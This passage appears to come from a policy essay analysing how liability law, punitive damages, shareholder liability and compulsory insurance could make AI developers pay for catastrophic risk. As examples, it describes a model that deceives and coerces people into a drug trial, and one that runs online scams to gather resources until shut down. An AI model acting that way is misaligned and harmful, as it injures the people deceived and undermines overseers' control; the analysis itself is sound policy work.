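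Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, argues that large investors can and do influence companies in this way. In Condon's hypothetical example, BlackRock, a huge asset manager, forces Chevron and Exxon to cut their emissions by 40%, which reduces their share prices by 20%. BlackRock would lose $6.3 billion on the two companies but avoid $9.7 billion of climate damage to the rest of its portfolio. Condon admits the calculation is oversimplified. Investors can vote against directors, influence managers' pay, propose resolutions or make their case in private. Condon points to the 39 climate proposals that shareholders withdrew in 2019 before a vote, which usually means the company had given them something they wanted.

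There are several reasons to doubt that this would work for D. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita 2023) points out that an index fund, which holds shares in nearly every company in a market, counts only harm to those companies, not harm to consumers or small businesses. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people but provide only 8% of the revenue of companies held by BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds. An epidemic that killed millions there might barely affect the funds.

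Tallarita also argues that funds care too little about climate damage because they heavily discount losses in the distant future. That argument is weaker for AI if a catastrophe could happen within a few years.

Fund managers also have little reason to intervene. Armour and Gordon note that clients judge fund managers against other funds, which own many of the same shares and would benefit equally from an intervention without paying for it. Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, doubts that such interventions would leave diversified investors better off, given these practical difficulties. D's managers often have pay linked to D's share price. In Armour and Gordon's example, the share price rises when the bank takes the dangerous gamble, because the price reflects only the bank's own potential gains and losses.

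Diversified investors have little influence over some companies. Index funds mostly hold listed companies, and founders often keep control after their companies go public. Tallarita (2021), summarizing *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, found that a founder or another main shareholder had a significant stake in half of the 20 largest US companies in the S&P 500 index. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. The most popular AI-governance proposal at Meta's May 2026 meeting got about 27% support, according to UAO Research (2026), which writes for large diversified investors. The proposal would have failed even if every shareholder except Zuckerberg had voted for it.

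Diversified investors don't seem to be trying very hard so far. Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) calls the largest US asset managers "noticeably silent" on how they will use their influence over AI. Of the 18 AI-related proposals that shareholders voted on in 2025, only five got more than 30% support from independent shareholders. The legal scholar Amelia Miazad reports that even on climate change, the largest managers have been leaving investor alliances because of political pressure and legal uncertainty.

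Investors may also be reluctant to slow AI down. The seven big technology companies most exposed to AI make up about 35% of the S&P 500, according to UAO Research's *What a Universal Owner Actually Owns When It Owns AI* (2026). Diversified shareholders would lose money if AI companies earned less, although they would also lose from an AI catastrophe.

### Founders and employees

People who run AI companies could die in a catastrophe, so they have much more to lose than their shares if they take the possibility seriously. Some of their statements suggest that they do. Trout cites a 2023 estimate by Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, of a 10% to 25% chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. Altman has said that the worst case is "lights out for all of us".

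But self-preservation is a weak reason for D to pay for the screening. Suppose a founder owns 10% of D, and the epidemic would kill one person in a thousand. The screening would cost the founder $190 million a year, net of what it saves D, and would reduce the founder's chance of dying by one in a million. Even a founder who valued their own life at $1 billion would gain only $1,000 a year. If the epidemic would kill everyone, they would gain $1 million a year, still far less than the screening would cost them.

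A person's life, like a company's assets, is a limited stake. A founder who dies in an epidemic loses no more if the epidemic also kills a billion other people. Reputation is also limited, because someone whose company has already caused a historic disaster has little reputation left to protect.

Concern for other people has no such limit, and it may be what makes some founders careful. But it can also make them race, because a founder who expects rivals to be reckless might think the safest course is to develop the technology first. Even if every founder were entirely altruistic, some would misjudge the danger. Trout calls this the unilateralist's curse, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues. If each of five founders has an independent 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, there is a 41% chance that at least one releases it.

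Employees could put pressure on the founders, since skilled staff are hard to replace. In 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman, the chief executive. The episode showed that staff have considerable power, but they used it to bring him back, and it doesn't show that they would use it to demand more spending on safety.

### How the race and the cap interact

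The cap makes racing more attractive. Suppose launching a model early would raise D's chance of winning a $1 trillion market by one percentage point, which is worth $10 billion. Launching early would also add 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a $5 trillion epidemic. The extra expected harm to society is $25 billion, but D's extra expected loss is only $0.5 billion. D will launch early because of the cap, and its rivals may then feel they have to do the same.

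The race also makes the cap harder to fix. Suppose the screening would delay D's products and shift $4 billion a year of D's profits to a rival. The screening would then cost D $6 billion a year instead of $2 billion, though the extra $4 billion isn't a loss to society, because the rival gets it.

| | Yearly cost of screening to D | Saving if D's losses are capped | Saving if D pays for all the harm |
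|---|---|---|---|
| With the race | $6 billion | $0.1 billion | $5 billion |
| Without the race | $2 billion | $0.1 billion | $5 billion |

D would pay for the screening only if it had to pay for all the harm and didn't have to worry about the race. Removing only the cap or only the race wouldn't change D's decision, so someone who considered each change separately might conclude that neither mattered.

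If the delay cost D less than $3 billion a year, removing the cap would be enough. Ending the race could never be enough by itself, because the screening would still cost $2 billion and save D only $0.1 billion. For accidents that D can afford, removing the cap would make no difference, but ending the race might.

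## The case for restoring the tail through liability law

Politicians who want AI developers to be more careful often propose making it easier to sue them. Suppose victims of D's model currently win half their cases, and a new law lets them win every case. D would pay twice as much for accidents on average, but it would have no more money to pay with. E would still be $100 billion, and the $2 billion screening would save D at most $0.1 billion a year.

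Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that strict liability can even work less well than negligence for the largest accidents. This is because, as Shavell explained, a careful company can escape liability under negligence.

One of Ramakrishnan's examples shows roughly how much this helps. A developer with $5 billion could cause a $200 billion disaster, and can choose one of three sets of safeguards or none. The last two columns show the cost of the safeguards plus the expected harm, and the cost of the safeguards plus the developer's expected payment.

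| Cost of safeguards | Chance of disaster | Total cost to society | Total cost to developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society does best if the developer spends $200 million, but under strict liability the developer spends $10 million. If courts accepted $50 million as reasonable care, the developer would spend that, because $50 million with no liability is cheaper than the $60 million total cost of spending $10 million and facing liability. If courts required $200 million, the developer would spend only $10 million and risk losing the lawsuit. Ramakrishnan expects a negligence rule to encourage both of the more expensive options, but on these numbers it encourages only the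 $50 million option.

### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed a way to charge developers for the missing tail before a catastrophe happens. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* sets out the proposal, and Weil defended it at length in a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*.

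Weil starts with strict liability, despite its weakness near insolvency, because negligence is hard to prove. A victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. Courts also focus on how an activity was carried out. If a driver hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth making, so they would be unlikely to decide that D should never have released its model. Weil therefore wants courts to treat the training and release of advanced AI as "abnormally dangerous", a legal category for activities that remain very risky even when people are careful. Weil considers this a modest extension of existing law but doesn't expect courts to make it unprompted.

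Ramakrishnan would keep the negligence standard and let juries infer negligence when a model does something egregious, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, and also worries that strict liability would discourage useful products. D's customers and the wider public get many of the benefits of its models without paying D for them, so if D had to pay for all the harm, it might hold back a model that did more good than harm.

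Strict liability makes D pay for the harm it has done, up to E. Weil also proposes something more unusual, punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss). Courts would award them when D's model causes harm that D can afford but that could easily have been much worse. Larger damages would have no effect after the epidemic, but after a small accident D still has $100 billion to pay them with.

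Weil's example is a model that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough willing patients, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The damage is limited, but a developer whose model behaves like this could not have been confident that the model would never do something far worse. A court would ask how much uninsurable harm a reasonable person in the developer's position would have expected at the time of training or release. The developer would pay that amount on top of the patients' losses.

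Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each victim's share:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

- N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for, such as human extinction.
- C_P is the victim's own loss, and C_T is all the payable harm that the developer should have expected from the model.
- E_P measures how far precautions against the victim's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If halving the injuries would halve the risk, it is 1. If halving them would reduce the risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
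- E_A is the average of that measure across all the payable harm.

Suppose D's model runs the trial and injures 400 patients, who lose $250,000 each, or $100 million in total. The model also makes billing errors that cost D's customers $100 million. Suppose D was almost certain to have some accidents of this size. Experts also persuade the court that releasing the model created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. US regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of that has an expected cost of $80 billion.

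Without the last part of the formula, the patients and the customers would each get half of the $80 billion. But stopping the model from deceiving people would probably do more to prevent a catastrophe than correcting its bills. If E_P is 0.8 for the patients and 0.2 for the customers, the average is 0.5. The patients then get $64 billion, or $160 million each, and the customers share $16 billion. This gives D a stronger reason to work on the deception than on the billing.

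The same method would change D's decisions about the epidemic, whose missing tail is $9.8 billion a year. Suppose D has a small but revealing accident every year, and courts charge it $9.8 billion each time. Screening would halve that charge and save D $5 billion a year in all, the same amount it saves society, so D would buy it. An early-warning system that cut the epidemic's cost to $1 trillion would save D $8 billion a year, although it saves D nothing under ordinary liability.

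### When the award exceeds what D can pay

Weil's method replaces a small chance of damages that a firm cannot pay with a larger chance of smaller damages, though these can also exceed what the firm can pay.

| Chance of extinction from the model | Punitive damages | What D could pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $8 billion | All of it |
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | All of it |
| 1 in 800,000 | $100 billion | All of it, just |
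| 1 in 100,000 | $800 billion | 12.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion | 1.25% |

If the risk is higher than one in 800,000, the judgment-proof problem returns. D would lose everything whether the risk was one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, so it would have no financial reason to make the model ten times safer. D would be better able to pay if courts put a lower value on each life, and they do tend to award less for a death than regulators' figures imply, partly because they don't count what the person's life was worth to that person. Weil regards this as a flaw in the law.

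Weil's damages can restore the whole tail only if individual models are quite safe. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that many people put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. Weil replied that courts would be judging a single system, not AI in general. But even if a 10% risk of extinction were spread evenly over 1,000 models, each would carry a risk of one in 10,000, and its developer would owe $8 trillion.

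### Warnings that never come

D pays punitive damages only if a small accident reveals the risk. If the chance of such an accident is 10% a year, a $9.8 billion award costs D only $0.98 billion a year on average. To charge D for the whole missing tail, the award has to be ten times as large, or $98 billion, which D could just afford. Weil's formula makes this adjustment because C_T is the payable harm that D should have *expected*, which is smaller when accidents are rarer. If the chance were 5%, the award would be $196 billion, and D could pay only about half. Similarly, D could pay the full charge for a one-in-a-million extinction risk only if the chance of a revealing accident happening first were at least 80%.

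Filan worried that a very capable AI might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, with no intermediate cases. Weil thinks intermediate cases are likely. A model might run online scams to gather resources until somebody shut it down, or pursue one short-term goal so strongly that the risk of being caught didn't deter it. Weil also thinks that few such cases are needed. If a statute announced the rule in advance, developers might take enough care to avoid ever paying, as long as they expected that a dangerous model's behavior would probably reveal the danger. But in *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concedes that the method would fail for catastrophes unlikely to come with warnings, and that other policies would have to deal with those.

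D might also prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Weil calls this "a failure mode I'm worried about" and relies on the punitive damages formula to discourage it. If D prevents half of its small accidents this way, the punitive award for each remaining one doubles, so D saves nothing on punitive damages. D could escape them only by eliminating small accidents altogether.

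That protection fails once the award reaches E. Suppose D starts with a 10% chance of a revealing accident, so it expects to pay $9.8 billion a year in punitive damages. If it cuts the chance to 5% and leaves the risk of an epidemic unchanged, the award should double to $196 billion. D can pay only $100 billion, so its expected payment falls to $5 billion a year. Removing half of these warnings saves D $4.8 billion a year, almost as much as the $5 billion it would save by screening its users. After removing them, D would save only $0.2 billion a year by screening, so it would no longer pay for it.

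Liability might also discourage D from looking for dangers. Ramakrishnan expects developers who fear lawsuits to investigate and disclose less, which matters because society relies on them to discover most of the risks. If D's researchers estimated a 0.2% yearly chance of an epidemic, that estimate would be the best evidence a plaintiff could have. Weil's standard includes what D *should* have known, so ignorance would not be a complete defence. But if D never carried out a study, victims would find it hard to prove what it would have found. Ramakrishnan concludes that the government or neutral experts need the power to check developers' work, whatever the liability rules.

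### Juries, judges and the Constitution

Someone has to decide whether the chance of extinction was one in a million or one in 100,000. Weil would leave this to juries, after they hear experts from both sides. Tests of a model's abilities and tendencies could supply some of the evidence. Juries already put a price on pain and suffering, and Weil argues that they needn't be accurate, provided their errors aren't biased in one direction. Weil adds that a regulator would need to know more than a jury, because it would have to know what to do about the risk as well as how large it was.

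But large random errors favour D when the right award is close to E, because D can't pay the largest awards. Suppose the right award is $80 billion, and juries set it at $20 billion half the time and $140 billion the other half. The average award is correct, but D would pay either $20 billion or $100 billion, an average of $60 billion.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raises the more practical concern that if awards vary widely and depend only loosely on what D did, D might learn little about which precautions would reduce them. It might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a fixed formula that raises damages according to how many items on a checklist of warning signs an accident matches. That would be more predictable, but Weil finds the formula arbitrary and doubts that items such as whether a system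 was "self-improving" have yes-or-no answers. A legislature could enact a better formula if someone devised one.

The legal obstacles are larger. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, whereas Weil would award them even if D had been careful. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits how far punitive damages can exceed the victim's loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few awards should go much above nine times that loss. Each patient in the drug trial would get 640 times their loss. At nine times the payable harm, D would owe $1.8 billion in punitive damages instead of $80 billion, so most of the tail would still be missing.

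Weil doesn't expect courts to remove these obstacles. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for harm that would otherwise go unpunished, and courts largely ignored them. Many lawyers see punitive damages as a way to express society's disapproval, which makes them hard to justify against a company that did nothing wrong. State legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement, and Weil thinks a clear statute might satisfy the Supreme Court's concern that defendants get fair notice of what they might owe. But the size of the awards could still be a problem, and Trout notes that punishing a company for harm that never happened would be unprecedented.

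### Shareholders, parent companies and officers

Weil's damages are meant to charge for the tail without increasing what D can pay. The alternative is to let victims also collect from someone else.

Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal would reach the most people. Shareholders would owe whatever accident victims couldn't collect from the company, in proportion to their holdings. Suppose D caused the epidemic and its shares had been worth $100 billion. Someone with $10,000 of them would lose the $10,000 and owe another $490,000. Investors would want to know how safe D was before buying its shares, and a dangerous company would find it harder to raise money.

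Each investor would owe only a fixed share, so nobody would have to worry about whether the other shareholders were rich, which answers part of Easterbrook and Fischel's case for limited liability. But an investor with few assets still couldn't pay the $490,000. Poor investors and shell companies would therefore value the shares more than rich investors would, and could end up owning them. To make the screening worthwhile, D's shareholders would need to be able to pay another $1.9 trillion between them, or $19 for every dollar invested in D. Courts would have to collect this from very large numbers of people, some of them abroad, in the aftermath of an epidemic. They would also have to decide whether to bill the people who owned the shares when D released the model or those who owned them when the victims sued.

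Piercing the corporate veil would help most where a rich parent company owns the developer. Suppose D belonged to a parent with another $1 trillion in assets. If courts could reach those assets, the screening would save the group $1.1 billion a year, still less than it costs. Courts rarely pierce the veil, so D's managers would have little reason to expect it.

A statute could make the result more predictable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states from a group that campaigns on AI risk, would impose strict liability for AI disasters, including accidents that kill at least 100 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who controls the company through day-to-day authority over training, testing or releasing models, but not passive investors, lenders, or board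 members without that authority. It would therefore reach a parent company that ran D's research but not an index fund that owned D's shares. It also seems to cover a founder who ran the research.

Founders don't have enough money to make much difference to victims. If D's founder had $20 billion besides shares in D, liability for the epidemic would raise the amount available from 2% of the harm to 2.4%. It also wouldn't necessarily change the founder's decision about screening. Screening costs a founder with 10% of D $190 million a year, net of what it saves D. With another $20 billion at risk, screening would save the founder an expected $20 million a year, leaving a net cost of $170 million.

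Personal liability may work better on salaried managers, who don't pay for the screening themselves. A manager with $10 million in savings and no shares would gain $10,000 a year from the reduced risk of losing those savings. Such a manager might be too cautious. But companies commonly buy insurance for their officers and promise to cover their legal costs, so a law would have to restrict both for the threat to be real. Prison is harder to pass on to the company, but a prison sentence, like the loss of savings, can't keep growing with the harm.

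Holding the right people liable is no use if courts cannot reach their assets. Weil warns in *The limits of liability* that strict rules in one country could drive AI development elsewhere. Victims might then win in court but be unable to collect, because a foreign developer may own little in their country. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments. Liability would also do little about the risks governments take with AI, because governments are often immune from lawsuits.

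### US law in late 2026

The Trump administration wants to rely mainly on existing liability law to make AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In October the White House's new AI task force told developers to report incidents immediately and remedy any harm. But few precedents establish how careful developers have to be or how to divide responsibility between a developer and the business that uses its model (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to apply to an AI agent acting on its own. Even if courts settled all these questions in favour of victims, D would owe damages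 more often but could pay no more than E.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, and the bill would make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. Stanciuc describes the developer's duty as putting reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. Neither civil liability nor a fine on the company could cost D more than E. Criminal penalties could add to the loss beyond E if prosecutors could use them against the people who run D, who could then go to prison as well as lose their shares.

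Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, and Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. These changes would help the patients in D's hospital attack, who had no contract with D and might struggle to prove negligence. The act wouldn't raise E. If Ramakrishnan is right, it could even weaken D's incentive to prevent the largest accidents, because D could no longer avoid liability by being careful.

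Two other federal proposals concern the same range of losses. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue over harmful AI systems as they would over defective toys, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would require developers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Both would give victims new claims against D without giving D more money to pay them.

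Congress could instead restrict state AI laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that a bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. That could block a state version of the Future of Life Institute's bill, which is aimed at AI development. Ordinary negligence law would be harder to describe as targeting AI development because it applies to everybody. The draft wouldn't leave catastrophic risks entirely to the companies, since it would also require large developers to address and disclose them.

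A more direct shield would give developers immunity from some lawsuits if they accepted outside audits and published information about their models. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses this as one of three approaches to harm by AI agents. Immunity from claims above a certain size would affect D in the same way as a lower E. If D owed nothing beyond the first $1 billion of any accident, and its losses had a tail index of 1, it would bear about 10% of the expected harm instead of 55%. The exchange could still reduce the risk of an epidemic if the auditors insisted on the screening, because ordinary liability gives D too little reason to buy it. But the immunity would weaken D's incentive to prevent accidents between $1 billion and $100 billion, where ordinary liability works.

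## The case for compulsory catastrophe insurance

Punitive damages could make D pay for a catastrophe in advance, but only out of money D already has, while insurance could add the insurer's money. D has little reason to insure against damages it could never pay, so a government that wanted D insured against them would have to require it.

Compulsory insurance could add money above E, so that victims of a catastrophe would recover more of their losses. It could also give an insurer a reason to find out how dangerous D is, set D's premium accordingly, and refuse cover unless D takes precautions. Insurers can add little money for a company as rich as D, so the case for a mandate depends mainly on whether insurers would make D more careful.

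### Cover that pays first and cover that pays last

Suppose D, with its $100 billion, buys a policy with a limit of $20 billion, the most the insurer will pay. If the policy pays first, the insurer pays the first $20 billion of any loss and D pays the next $100 billion. If it pays last, D pays the first $100 billion and the insurer pays the next $20 billion. Victims can collect up to $120 billion either way, but the two policies affect D very differently.

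With a tail index of 1, D expects to lose $280 million a year without insurance.

- If the policy pays last, the insurer covers losses between $100 billion and $120 billion. It expects to pay 0.05 × ln(120/100) = 0.009, or $9 million a year. D still expects to lose $280 million.
- If the policy pays first, the insurer expects to pay 0.05 × (1 + ln 20) = 0.2, or $200 million a year. D's expected loss falls to 0.05 × ln(120/20) = 0.09, or $90 million.

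Victims gain the same $9 million a year whether the policy pays first or last. If it pays first, the rest of the insurer's $200 million replaces money that D would have paid them itself, so the policy mostly protects D's shareholders and could make D careless about accidents costing less than $20 billion. A policy that pays last leaves D's own losses unchanged and raises the limit on what victims can collect.

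The extra $9 million recovers about 4% of the missing tail of $230 million a year. With a tail index of 0.5, the same policy pays 0.1 × (√120 − √100) = 0.095, or $95 million a year, which is only about 1% of the $9 billion missing tail.

### How much money insurers could add

Trout's $20 billion estimate, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, starts from the largest single liability policies, which cover businesses such as airlines and nuclear operators and appear to have limits in the low billions. Some companies hold several policies, and Trout concludes that their total cover is "certainly no greater than $20 billion".

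This is an estimate of what insurers sell now, and they might sell more under a mandate. But US property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus, the capital they hold beyond what they expect to owe, of only about $1.1 trillion. That surplus also has to back their policies on hurricanes, fires and car crashes. If they committed all of it to insuring D, they could pay for less than a quarter of a $5 trillion epidemic.

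| Cover above D's $100 billion | Share of missing tail recovered, index 2 | Index 1 | Index 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 17% | 4% | 1% |
| $100 billion | 51% | 15% | 5% |
| $1.1 trillion | 93% | 54% | 27% |

Insurance recovers the largest share of the missing tail when the index is 2, but that tail is then only $0.5 million a year. Insurance is also more useful for small companies. For a start-up with $1 billion and the same accidents as D, $20 billion of cover would recover 33% of the missing tail at an index of 1, though still only about 4% at 0.5.

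A government could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. Trout reports that economic theory tends to favour a minimum when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance when it mainly controls how bad the accident is. A $20 billion minimum would have no effect on D, which already has five times as much.

### What an insurer could make D do

Insurance normally makes people less careful because someone else bears part of the loss, an effect economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance can still reduce harm if the company's incentives were already poor and the insurer works hard enough to improve the company's behaviour.

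Insurers can reduce the risks they cover in several ways. They can make policyholders pay part of each claim, charge riskier customers more, inspect policyholders, and require certain precautions as a condition of cover. They can also refuse to pay if the policyholder was grossly negligent. Some insurers fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

Not all of these would work for cover that starts above E. If a policy pays first, D has to worry that the insurer will reject its claim and leave it to find the $20 billion itself. If the policy pays last, D has already lost everything by the time the insurer gets involved, so rejecting the claim would hurt only the victims. A mandate would therefore have to forbid rejection, and the insurer would have to influence D beforehand, through the premium or the conditions of the policy.

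The premium would only modestly increase D's incentive to screen users. The epidemic has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, so an insurer would charge D $40 million a year to break even on $20 billion of cover. Screening users would halve that chance and save D $20 million in premiums. This would raise D's gain from screening from $100 million to $120 million, but the screening costs $2 billion.

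Trout argues that premiums make firms pay now for losses that may come later. A start-up that expects to run out of money within two years has little reason to worry about an accident in ten, but it has to pay this year's premium. Premiums can also correct managers' optimism. If D's managers thought the epidemic was a tenth as likely as it is, they would spend at most $10 million a year to halve the chance. If an insurer estimated the risk more accurately and offered a $20 million discount for doing so, they would spend up to $30 million. If they judged the risk correctly, they would spend $100 million even without insurance.

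But a premium only makes a firm pay in advance for the losses that the policy covers, and the policy covers only $20 billion of the $4.9 trillion that D couldn't pay. The new product that earns D $1 billion a year and adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an epidemic would raise the premium by only $20 million, so D would still launch it.

Conditions on coverage could have a much larger effect. If D can't operate legally without insurance, an insurer can shut it down by refusing to cover it. D would agree to almost anything to avoid that, including the $2 billion screening.

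A mandate would give the insurer the power to make D screen its users but little reason to use it, because the insurer's loss is capped too and screening would save it only $20 million a year. If several insurers were competing for D's business, one that insisted on screening would lose D to one that didn't. A single insurer wouldn't have that problem, but D would be willing to pay it an extra $1 billion a year to drop the demand, and an insurer that wanted to make money would accept.

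### Trout's mandate

Much therefore depends on who the insurer is. Trout's preferred mandate would cover only catastrophic risks, which the article defines as rare, sudden accidents costing more than $100 million. Trout wants it to encourage a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers, ideally a mutual, owned by its policyholders. The mandate would also ban pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company.

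Without that ban, big developers would probably insure themselves. Trout (2026) notes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that companies such as Google and Microsoft already have captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. If D put $20 billion of its own money into a captive, it would have $80 billion left, and victims could still collect only $100 billion in total. The captive would also be unable to refuse its owner's business.

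A mutual could draw on other developers' money, and no single member would control its board. Its members would also have more reason than an ordinary insurer to demand precautions, because voters and regulators might turn against all of them if one developer caused an epidemic.

Suppose five developers like D each have a 0.2% yearly chance of causing the epidemic, and each is worth $1 trillion to its shareholders because of expected profits. Suppose also that D would lose all its value if it caused the epidemic and half if a rival did.

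- If D alone screens its users, its shareholders save $1 billion a year, half of what the screening costs.
- If all five developers screen their users, D's shareholders also save 0.1% of $500 billion for each of the four rivals. Their total saving is $3 billion a year, which is more than D's own screening costs.

D would therefore refuse to screen voluntarily but vote for a rule that made everyone do it. It would still vote for the rule as long as each rival's epidemic would cost D at least a quarter of its value. This is the best argument for a mutual, and it doesn't depend on how much cover the mutual can provide. Members could also share the cost of research that each would otherwise leave to the others.

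An industry association could write the same rule without selling insurance, as one did for the US nuclear industry after Three Mile Island. A mutual insurer could enforce it better by charging careless members more or threatening to withdraw their cover, especially if membership were compulsory. But the members' losses would still be capped, so they would have no reason to pay for the early-warning system if an epidemic would ruin the industry with or without it.

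By January 2026 Trout was treating compulsion as a fallback. The government would first encourage developers to form a mutual insurer by signalling that it wouldn't oppose one. Federal law exempts insurers from many competition rules, but not from the rule against boycotts, so the mutual couldn't arbitrarily keep a newcomer out. If developers didn't form one, the government could make them buy cover and more or less force insurers to sell it through a shared company. Trout expects that arrangement to be more expensive and more adversarial than a mutual.

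### Lessons from cyber insurance

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are the best-known critics of relying on insurers as regulators. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* summarises the critics' evidence that insurers have often failed to control moral hazard or to coordinate with each other. Some have charged too little to win customers. Others have encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information, which protects them from lawsuits without making anyone safer.

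In 2025 Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff applied this argument to AI, using the history of insurance against cyberattacks. They doubt that insurers will price policies to reward developers for reducing risk. For years cyber insurers relied on long annual questionnaires in which companies described their own security. After an attack, some insurers provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company, because a written report could be used as evidence of negligence. This made the company harder to sue, but it also meant the company learned less about how to prevent the next attack.

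An insurer covering D might do the same. Suppose victims of the epidemic would be certain to win in court. Halving the chance of an epidemic would save the insurer $20 million a year, but so would halving the victims' chance of winning, and lawyers might well be able to do that for less money.

Trout accepts this criticism and proposes changes to the law. Holding developers strictly liable for catastrophes would give lawyers less to argue about and insurers more reason to prevent accidents. In cybersecurity, laws that force companies to disclose breaches have already made it harder to hide evidence. Trout thinks California's new law on advanced AI, which requires large developers to report their safeguards and protects whistleblowers, will also help.

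Trout also argues that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed on some basic requirements, such as multi-factor authentication. Cyber insurance is profitable, which Trout takes as evidence that insurers can price a fast-changing risk reasonably well overall. But an insurer can become profitable without making anyone safer. Semafor reports that insurers recovered from heavy cyber losses partly by raising premiums and covering less.

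Even a crude premium, based only on a company's size and how widely customers use its products, would discourage some risky growth. Trout hopes this would slow the race between developers. It might slow a start-up short of cash, but a premium of $40 million a year is too small to matter to D.

### Where insurers have reduced harm

Insurers have a better record with some older technologies. Trout describes how fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build with brick and improved firefighters' equipment. Property insurers later paid for safety standards for electrical goods, and car insurers funded crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. After US states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and the injury rate fell by half between 1926 and 1945.

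Other things were also changing, including the machines, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement was due to insurers. Fires, car crashes and factory injuries are common enough that an insurer gets thousands of claims a year and can see which precautions work, but an insurer of AI catastrophes might go decades without a claim.

Nuclear power is a closer match. Insurers there inspect plants, rate their safety and model possible accidents, alongside government regulators and a scheme that pools operators' liability. By the 1970s they had estimated about one serious incident for every 400 years of running a reactor, while the latest government report at the time estimated one for every 20,000. In a country with 100 reactors, that would mean an incident every 4 years rather than every 200. The insurers' estimate turned out to be right to within a factor of ten, although they had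 very little data. Serious incidents at US plants have since fallen by more than 90%, which Trout attributes partly to insurers.

This is good evidence that insurers can estimate a rare risk when they know they are covering it. It comes from only one industry, though, and Trout agrees that the speed of change in AI will make its risks harder to estimate. They are easier to estimate in another way, because an insurer can hire people to attack an AI model and see what it does, whereas nobody can cheaply test what makes a reactor melt down.

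An insurer needs access to an AI model to assess its risks. Anthropic initially gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Pocock, of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, asks what happens to insurance when developers keep their most capable models from the people who would normally evaluate them. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) reports Gallagher Re's view that unreliable tests make the problem worse. An insurance mandate could help by requiring developers to let their insurer test unreleased models.

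Trout also notes that even the sceptics think a dedicated, independent insurer can work if it has enough power and enough at stake. Studies of environmental accidents suggest that insurance mandates can work too. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether governments could create such an insurer for AI, since ordinary competing insurers are unlikely to fill that role on their own.

### Insurers' retreat in 2026

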